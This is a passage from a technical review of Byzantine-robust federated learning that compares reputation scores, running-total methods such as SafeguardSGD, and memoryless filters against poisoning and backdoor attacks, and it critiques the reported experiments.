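| Sends exactly 0.3 in every round, with no noise | Scores higher than honest clients | 30 |
| Adds 3 to a normal gradient in one round out of ten | 100 | 165 |

An attacker that sends exactly 0.3 never triggers the filter, so it has a better record than an honest client. Verdicts work slightly better against the attacker in the last row, which pushes just as hard on average but in obvious bursts. A reputation system is therefore better suited to occasional obvious attacks than to constant small ones.

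Some systems accumulate graded measurements, such as cosine similarities, which contain more information than a yes-or-no judgment. But a similarity score doesn't record the direction in which an update differs, so small pushes in the same direction don't add up in the scores as they do in a sum of gradients. FLARE's consistency signal doesn't help either, because an attacker that always pushes the same way looks consistent.

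Verdicts take much less storage than sums of gradients. A beta score needs two numbers per client, whereas a sum of gradients needs one per parameter for each client, or 43 million numbers for 100 clients and FLARE's digit model. The server also has to see each client's gradients, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Excluding clients by their running totals

Two methods combine these approaches. They add up gradients, as in the example above, but use the totals to exclude individual clients, as a reputation system would.

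ByzantineSGD comes from Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The server keeps a running total of each client's gradients and permanently removes any client whose total is too far from a median of all the totals. It also checks two other things:

- The latest gradient must not be too far from the others, which catches large sudden attacks.
- A second total multiplies each gradient by how far the model has moved from its starting point. An attacker could otherwise push in opposite directions at different times, so that the pushes cancelled out in the first total but still did harm.

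The limit on the first total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If honest gradients are always within 1 of the true gradient, the limit for 100 clients and 10,000 rounds is about 1,770, for a 5% chance of error. An attacker can therefore push by up to about 0.18 per round without the server removing it. Over a million rounds, that falls to 0.02 per round.

Alistarh and colleagues proved that honest clients almost always stay within the limits, and that attackers who stay within them can do little harm. Ignoring constants, if 10 of 100 clients are malicious, their method takes about twice as many rounds as training with no attackers, while worker momentum takes 11 times as many. The better guarantee relies on stronger assumptions. Every honest gradient must be within a fixed distance of the true one, and the problem must be convex, which rules out neural networks.

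*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to neural networks with SafeguardSGD. It keeps two totals for each client, one over a short window and one over a long window, and removes a client if either total deviates too far. The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four of them malicious. Krum was tested against only three attackers because it can't handle four out of ten. Training on the honest clients alone gave 91.7% accuracy.

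| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.4% | 33.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 70.9% | 22.4% |
| Flipped labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Outdated gradients | 91.4% | 29.4% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Reversed gradients at 0.6 of normal length | 89.3% | 21.4% | 28.7% | 74.5% |
| Reversed gradients at 0.7 of normal length | 92.1% | 21.6% | 24.5% | 33.4% |

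The ALIE row is the clearest evidence that memory helps, because SafeguardSGD caught every attacker and all the memoryless filters failed. In some other rows, the advantage may look larger than it is, because the median was probably a poor choice of filter for this task. It did badly even against flipped labels, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe as a weak attack.

SafeguardSGD caught none of the clients that flipped labels or sent outdated gradients, but these clients did no measurable damage. The most harmful attack came from clients that sent reversed gradients at 0.6 of normal length, which was just within SafeguardSGD's limits. These clients escaped removal and lowered the model's accuracy by about 2.4 points. At 0.7, the server began to catch some of them and the accuracy loss disappeared.

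In another test, the attackers behaved honestly at first and then switched to ALIE. Each attacker's distance from the median then grew in proportion to the number of rounds since the switch, so the server soon detected the attacker. Honest gradients earn no credit here to offset later harmful ones, so earlier good behaviour gives an attacker little protection.

A system with memory still needs a filter that works within each round. In SafeguardSGD, the server applies each round's gradients before it removes anyone, so every attacker gets at least one update into the model. Karimireddy and colleagues found that this is a serious weakness. When they had four of ten clients send random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 million, a single round ruined the model beyond recovery. Allen-Zhu and colleagues had mentioned that a simple check on the latest gradient, like the one in ByzantineSGD,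 could catch such messages, but their basic algorithm doesn't include it.

Setting the limits is also difficult. In the experiments, an automated process chose them, but it needed a trial run on a client known to be honest. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that SafeguardSGD used different limits for different attacks in some tests, and an attacker can change its method after the server has set the limits.

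### When malicious clients change

Memoryless filters have an advantage that Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They need a limit on how many clients are malicious in each round, but it doesn't matter which ones. Methods with memory can go wrong if an attacker takes over different clients over time, and the problem generally gets worse with longer memory. Dorfman and colleagues compared how far back each method looks. The last column applies their formulas to a run of 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants:

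| Method | Length of memory for *T* rounds | For 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD | *T* | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | $T^{5/8}$ | 316 |
| Worker momentum | $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 |
| DynaBRO | log *T* | 13, all within the current round |

SafeguardSGD can readmit every client at the end of each long window and start again. This gives clients that have recovered from a fault another chance, and accuracy remained high under the ALIE attack when Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried it. But it works only if clients switch between honest and harmful behavior when a new window begins, and Dorfman and colleagues see no reason to expect that. An attacker that knew the schedule could also plan around it, since each reset readmits excluded attackers.

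Dorfman and colleagues also designed an attack on worker momentum that exploits its memory. Suppose there are three clients and β is 0.99, so each average covers about 100 rounds. The attacker corrupts the first client's gradients for 33 rounds, then the second's, then the third's, and repeats the cycle. Only one client is malicious at any time, but each client's average still contains about half of the bias the attacker added when that client's next turn comes. So all three averages are always biased in the same direction, and no filter can find an honest majority among them.

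In a simulation of 3,000 rounds in which the malicious client changed 90 times, the error settled at a higher level when the attack was stronger. When the same client was malicious throughout, a stronger attack made no clear difference. The rotating attack works only if it corrupts the gradients that go into a client's average, for example through poisoned data. If the attacker only altered messages on their way to the server, the client's own average would stay clean.

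DynaBRO avoids the problem by averaging only gradients from the same round, when the server knows which ones came from the same client. Clients that change sides between rounds don't affect the guarantee. The limit of about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds applies to rounds in which a client changes sides partway through its calculations. To handle these rounds, the server checks whether the averages of a larger and a smaller batch differ by more than noise could explain. If they do, it uses only one gradient from each client.

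Beyond the limit, the error bound grows in proportion to the number of such rounds. The method also needs more computation. In a run of 10,000 rounds, each client computes up to about 20 gradients per round on average.

Reputation scores face the same trade-off between adapting quickly and retaining enough evidence. If the gap is 0.2 and clients switch between honest and malicious behavior every 50 rounds, a forgetting factor of 0.99 adapts too slowly and one of 0.9 retains too little evidence, so the server needs a better filter.

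### When honest clients have different data

The proofs for all these methods assume that honest clients have the same kind of data, so that differences between their gradients average out over time. With non-IID data, some differences are permanent. If a children's hospital's gradients differ from the others by 0.3 in every round, its running total looks the same as that of the attacker who adds 0.3. A longer memory provides stronger evidence that the hospital is unusual, but doesn't show whether it is malicious.

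Worker momentum has a similar difficulty because it reduces the random noise in each client's message but not the lasting differences between clients. Attackers can still hide among those differences. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025), which deals with clients that take part in only some rounds, describes two remedies from earlier research. Both average gradients before applying the filter. Bucketing averages them within small groups of clients, while nearest-neighbour mixing averages each client's gradient with the ones most similar to it. Averaging makes honest messages more alike, but it also mixes any malicious gradients with honest ones.

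Momentum does not always protect accuracy from attacks when clients' data are very uneven. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), two methods based on worker momentum lost much of their accuracy on handwritten digits under an attack designed to exploit differences between clients' data. The paper attributes such failures to clients' averages drifting apart. Its own method, Byrd-NAFL, uses Nesterov momentum and had the best or second-best accuracy in every digit test with non-IID data. In another comparison, it beat the next-best method by 10 to 14 percentage points under the same attack.

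Theory has begun to cover more realistic conditions. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) analyses random noise and differences in data together, with and without worker momentum, and proves that its bounds on the error caused by attackers are tight. *Bant* (2025), a method based on trust scores, also allows the set of honest clients to change over time. Its analysis still needs a limit on how far an honest client's gradient can be from the average, and a hospital with sufficiently unusual patients could exceed any limit strict enough to stop attackers.

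## Experiments comparing reputation with filtering alone

To find out what a reputation score adds, an experimenter can run the same filter twice under the same attack, once using only the current round's updates and once also using scores accumulated over earlier rounds. If the clients, their data and the random seeds stay the same, any difference in the result comes from the scores. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that memoryless filters have a limit, but only a test like this can show whether a particular reputation score overcomes it.

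Few papers report this comparison. Most set a complete reputation system against Krum or the trimmed mean, as Younesi and colleagues did with FLARE. The two sides then also differ in what they measure and how strictly they filter. (FLARE's ablation removed the decay of scores, not the scores themselves.)

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* reports that SSMTD, a reputation system that tracks clients over time, flagged 47% of honest updates under a backdoor attack. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which has no memory, flagged 26%. This comparison is misleading as a test of memory because SSMTD uses the median score as its cutoff and so rejects about half the clients in every round.

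Plots of scores over time also don't show whether reputation improves on filtering alone. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, honest clients' scores stay above 0.85 while attackers' fall below 0.3. That gap shows that the filter can tell the two groups apart, but the model might be just as safe if the server kept no record of past rounds.

### R2CFL with and without reputation

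The most direct test is in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning*, where Bouchiha and Blanc present a system called R2CFL. Its filter first replaces each update with an average of that update and its *k* nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum then keeps the mixed updates that lie closest together. Without reputation, every update in the average has equal weight. With reputation, the weight of client *j*'s update in client *i*'s average is

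$$w_{ij} = \frac{1-\gamma}{k+1} + \gamma\,\frac{L_j}{\sum_l L_l}$$

Here $L_j$ is client *j*'s reputation score, the sum covers client *i* and its neighbours, and γ is the share of the weight that depends on reputation. γ rises from zero during a warm-up period.

The main experiments had 20 clients, six of them malicious, and used pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. One attack, optimised model poisoning, pushed the model in a harmful direction in every round while staying close to honest updates. The other two, Neurotoxin and A3FL, planted backdoors during a limited window, such as rounds 60 to 80. With non-IID data, the detection rates were:

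| Dataset | Attack | TPR without reputation | TPR with reputation | FPR without reputation | FPR with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Neurotoxin | 0.963 | 0.968 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Clothing | A3FL | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| Clothing | Model poisoning | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Traffic signs | Neurotoxin | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| Traffic signs | A3FL | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.236 | 0.229 |
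| Traffic signs | Model poisoning | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Neurotoxin | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| CIFAR-10 | A3FL | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| CIFAR-10 | Model poisoning | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Reputation made almost no difference. It never changed the true positive rate (TPR) by more than 0.008, including in nine more comparisons with similar data. Six attackers each sending one backdoored update per round for 21 rounds produce 126 in total, so a change of 0.008 corresponds to detecting one more or one fewer update.

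The filter also left reputation very little to improve, since it already caught at least 95% of malicious updates. Its false positive rates of about 25% leave little room for improvement because they mostly reflect how many clients the server drops. On the clothing data, the backdoor figures match a rule that drops exactly six clients every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. (Bouchiha and Blanc say that the server keeps 13 of the 20, which would mean dropping seven.) Over 100 rounds, such a rule drops 600 updates, of which at most 126 can be malicious. Even a perfect detector would therefore drop 474 of the 1,874 honest updates, a false positive rate of 25.3%.

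Reputation had more room to improve detection when Bouchiha and Blanc increased the number of clients from 20 to 100. The TPR fell from 0.97 to 0.85 without reputation, and from 0.96 to 0.86 with it. They conclude that reputation neither improves nor harms the underlying filter's detection. Yet the filter's verdicts should have contained enough information to improve it. With a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of about 0.25, the formula for adding up verdicts gives an error below 5% after 17 attacking rounds, if the filter's mistakes are independent.

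R2CFL's design probably explains why reputation didn't help. Within a task, the score affects only the mixing step, where it has no effect if a client and its neighbours all have the same score. With *k* = 5 and six attackers sending similar updates, each attacker's nearest neighbours would be the other five attackers. All six would have similarly low scores, so their weights would be about equal.

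Reputation can even help to hide an attacker whose neighbours are honest. Suppose the attacker sends 12 and its five neighbours each send 0. Equal weights give a mixed update of 2. If the weights depend entirely on reputation, with a score of 0.1 for the attacker and 0.8 for each neighbour, the mixed update is 0.29. This smaller update does less harm, but Multi-Krum is also less likely to detect it. In an additional test on traffic signs, making the weights depend entirely on reputation instead of half on it lowered the TPR from 0.97 to 0.92.

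R2CFL's reputation score also depends mostly on recent rounds. In the printed formula, the forgetting factor within a task is 0.95(1 − γ). Bouchiha and Blanc found that a γ of 0.5 worked best, which makes the factor 0.475 and gives a verdict from five rounds ago about 2% of the weight of a new one. With γ at 1, the score depends only on the latest round. The test therefore provides little evidence about what a longer record could do.

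### The delayed attack

Bouchiha and Blanc also varied when the attack began, using A3FL on the clothing data. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of test images carrying the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class:

| Attack begins | Multi-Krum | Mixing without reputation | Mixing with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.097 |
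| Round 30 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.096 |
| Round 60 | 0.097 | 0.096 | 0.096 |

They write that the version with reputation had the lowest attack success rate at every starting time and that its advantage grew slightly as the attack came later, which they take as a sign that accumulated reputation keeps suppressing the backdoor. The table doesn't support this, because the advantage over mixing without reputation is 0.001 for the two earlier attacks and disappears for the latest one.

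All nine figures may be what a model with no backdoor would produce. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) describes a test set of 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes. If the attacker wants every image labelled as a bag, a model that ignores the trigger will still label about 10% of them as bags, because about 10% are bags. A difference of 0.001 would then be ten images.

*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only images from other classes. Counted that way, a model with 90% accuracy and evenly spread mistakes would have a success rate of about 1% with no backdoor. A rate of 9.6–9.8% therefore suggests that Bouchiha and Blanc included the target class. Measuring the rate in a run without attackers would have shown whether they did, but they entered it as 0 and called it "trivially" so. If the rate without a backdoor is about 10%, all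 three defences stopped the backdoor, leaving no effect for reputation to reduce.

Multi-Krum's false positive rate in this experiment rose from 0.07 to 0.18 and then 0.26 as the attack came later. A simple explanation is that the server always drops seven of the 20 clients, which would produce the same rates. If the attack begins at round 60, the server drops seven honest clients in each of the first 60 rounds and about one in each of the last 40. That is 460 of 1,760 honest updates, or 26%. Bouchiha and Blanc instead suggest that attackers had more time to blend in, so the filter mistook more honest clients for attackers.

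### Simulated scores and AutoDFL

Bouchiha and Blanc simulated R2CFL's published reputation scores rather than taking them from its training runs. They used each filter's measured true and false positive rates as probabilities to draw verdicts on clients at random. On the non-IID clothing data, honest clients finished with an average score of 0.82 under R2CFL's filter, and attackers with 0.10. The simulation shows that the scores reflect the filter's accuracy, as intended, but it can't show that using the scores protects a model.

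The simulation also makes the scores look more effective in one respect than they would be in a real run. It applies the TPR measured during the attack to every round, but the backdoor attackers behaved honestly before their attack began, so in a real run they would have built up good scores first.

AutoDFL, one of the systems in the comparison, scores a client by how much its update improves the model's accuracy and reduces its loss. In the R2CFL tests, the server kept the highest-scoring clients in each round. On traffic signs, under Neurotoxin and with similar data across clients, the resulting verdicts were often wrong, with 18% of malicious updates and 31% of honest ones flagged. The 31% figure covers all 100 rounds. The rate during the attack was probably about 35%, since the results again fit a rule that drops six clients per round.

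A reputation score built from these verdicts would favour the attackers. If the attack went on long enough, a beta score without forgetting would settle near 0.82 for malicious clients and 0.65 for honest ones. (Bouchiha and Blanc's text says that attackers' simulated reputations under AutoDFL reached about 0.85 with non-IID data. The highest figure in their table is 0.42.)

The original results in *AutoDFL* (Dif, Bouchiha and colleagues, 2025) don't address this weakness. The paper emphasises speed and cost, reporting over 3,000 blockchain transactions per second and processing charges up to 20 times lower. Bouchiha also co-wrote the later paper, which therefore reports unfavourable results for one of his own earlier designs.

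### The large gain reported for HRA

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, by Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, reports a far larger benefit. Their system, HRA, reached 98.66% accuracy with a filter and reputation together, 84.77% with the filter alone and 78.52% with reputation alone. Adding reputation to the same filter appears to have raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

HRA measures each update's distance from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. An update within a distance of 3 gets a weight φ of 1, and the weight falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 7. A client's reputation *r* is a moving average of its past weights, and its update counts in proportion to *r* × φ.

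If a client misbehaves in the same way every round, its *r* settles at φ, so its combined weight becomes φ². Suppose three honest clients have φ = 1 and seven attackers have φ = 0.3. With the filter alone, the attackers have 2.1/5.1, or 41%, of the total weight. With reputation, they eventually have 0.63/3.63, or 17%. But a server with no memory could get the same 17% from the first round by squaring φ. The experiment doesn't test a squared filter, so some or all of the gain may come from stricter weighting rather than from memory of past rounds.

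The strictness of the limits clearly affects accuracy. Raising the outer limit from 7 to 20 reduced the full system's accuracy to 72.60%, and limits of 10 and 20 reduced it to 55.35%. The paper attributes these losses to excluding too many honest updates, but by its own formula, higher limits admit more updates, including malicious ones. The paper doesn't report retuning the limits for the filter alone. Bulyan, a memoryless filter that combines Krum-style selection with a trimmed mean, reached 96.15% on the same data, much closer to the full system than HRA's own filter came.

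The test conditions were also unusual. Ten clients trained a simple model (logistic regression) to separate attacks from normal traffic on a private 5G network, and seven of them were malicious. If all seven had sent the same update, the geometric median would have been that update, and HRA would have rated them above the honest clients. HRA presumably worked because the malicious clients' updates differed. Sheikhi and colleagues describe several kinds of attack, including flipped labels, random noise and reversed updates.

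Some of the statistics are also inconsistent. The text says that HRA's advantage over every other method is significant, with all p-values below 0.05, but six of the nine p-values in the table are above 0.05. The p-value for Krum is 0.66, even though Krum's accuracy was 75 points lower. With five runs and the spread the paper reports, a gap that large should give a p-value below 0.001. These problems don't prove that the 14-point gain is wrong, but the experiment needs to be repeated with a better control before anyone relies on the result.

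### Three smaller comparisons

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment, which found no benefit from reputation over filtering alone. Shrestha and Joshi trained a digit classifier with 50 clients, ten of which flipped their labels throughout. Ten clients took part in each of 100 rounds. Every method used the same data split, attackers and participant schedule, and the experiment ran with five random seeds.

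One version weighted each update by how it changed accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, compared with the other updates in that round. Another used a trust score that also drew on the client's history. Final accuracy was:

| Weighting | Moderately uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 72.82% | 79.63% |
| Current round's score | 98.39% | 96.54% |
| Trust score with history | 98.41% | 96.43% |

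Scoring the updates had a very large effect, but also using scores from earlier rounds had no detectable effect. This was only a weak test of using past scores, because 70% of the trust score came from the current round. The rest came from a running average of past scores and from how often the client had taken part.

Shrestha and Joshi also tried a version that rejected suspicious updates and weighted the rest by trust. With moderately uneven data, its final trust scores completely separated honest clients from attackers, but its accuracy was 98.37%, no better than the version with no history. With very uneven data, it rejected 23% of honest updates and accuracy fell to 95.25%. The rejection rule used only the current round, so it could reject updates from honest clients with good records.

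*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026) adds reputation to a filter against backdoors in network intrusion detection. The filter compares clients' models with one that the server trains on clean data. Adding a moving average of each client's past scores lowered the attack success rate from 0.49 to 0.39 and left performance on ordinary traffic unchanged. This is weak evidence for reputation, because there were only six runs and the standard deviation between them was 0.28 without the moving average and 0.25 with it. Training also lasted only three rounds, so even in the last round the server had scores from just two earlier rounds.

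The best case for accumulating evidence comes from a different kind of decision, which is what to import from other sites' models. In *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?*, Xu and Leung (2026) simulated 13 medical sites that each choose which parts of the others' models to import. Each site tests an import on its own patients and accepts it only when confident that it helps. A version that accumulated evidence accepted 55% of the useful imports after 600 rounds, while one that decided from a single round's evidence accepted none.

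A site may learn almost nothing from one round, even if its test is sound, because the samples are small. With 100 observations, the simplest bound in the paper leaves an uncertainty of ±0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1. After 100 such rounds, this falls to ±0.046.

Xu and Leung also found that relying on old evidence let in more harmful imports. The version just described, which judged imports against the site's current model, accepted only 2% of those that would harm that model. A version that judged them against a model frozen early in training accepted 29%. Those imports would have helped the site's old model, but the model had since changed. A client's reputation could similarly go out of date if updates that were useful early in training no longer help.

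### Limits of the evidence

The experiments on attacks mostly used conditions that should favor reputation. In the main R2CFL and HRA tests, there were at most 20 clients and each took part in every round, so the server quickly built up a record of each one. Shrestha and Joshi's clients took part about 20 times each, far more often than a phone in a population of a million would. Identities were fixed, so no client could whitewash its record by rejoining under a new one.

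The attackers also did not adapt to their reputation scores. R2CFL's delayed attackers started in a preset round, and Shrestha and Joshi's flipped labels throughout. Tusar and Sazid tested an attacker that adapted to the filter by trying to make its model look normal, but it did not try to manage its reputation. Sheikhi and colleagues leave attackers that build trust as an open problem. An attacker that monitored the weight given to its updates and stopped attacking whenever that weight fell would be a harder test for all of these systems.

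Memory of past rounds should matter most when the filter is weak. R2CFL's filter caught over 95% of malicious updates in the main experiments, so its results don't rule out a benefit with weaker filters or subtler attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues found that memory helped against ALIE, but they used worker momentum, not reputation scores. A fair test of reputation would combine a weak filter with an attack like ALIE and include a memoryless version tuned just as carefully.

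No one seems to have independently replicated these comparisons. R2CFL's code is public, so others could rerun its tests, but HRA's comparison of its parts used only the private 5G data. Tusar and Sazid came closest when they rebuilt P4P, a defence that includes suspicion scores accumulated over time, from its published description. P4P's designers had reported gains in accuracy, but the rebuilt version classified traffic no better than plain averaging, and the backdoor succeeded at least 99% of the time. Tusar and Sazid blame missing details about the settings, which may have led their version to exclude honest clients with unusual data, and draw no conclusion about the original. They also found that one defence's apparently large advantage in a three-run pilot disappeared when they doubled the number of runs.
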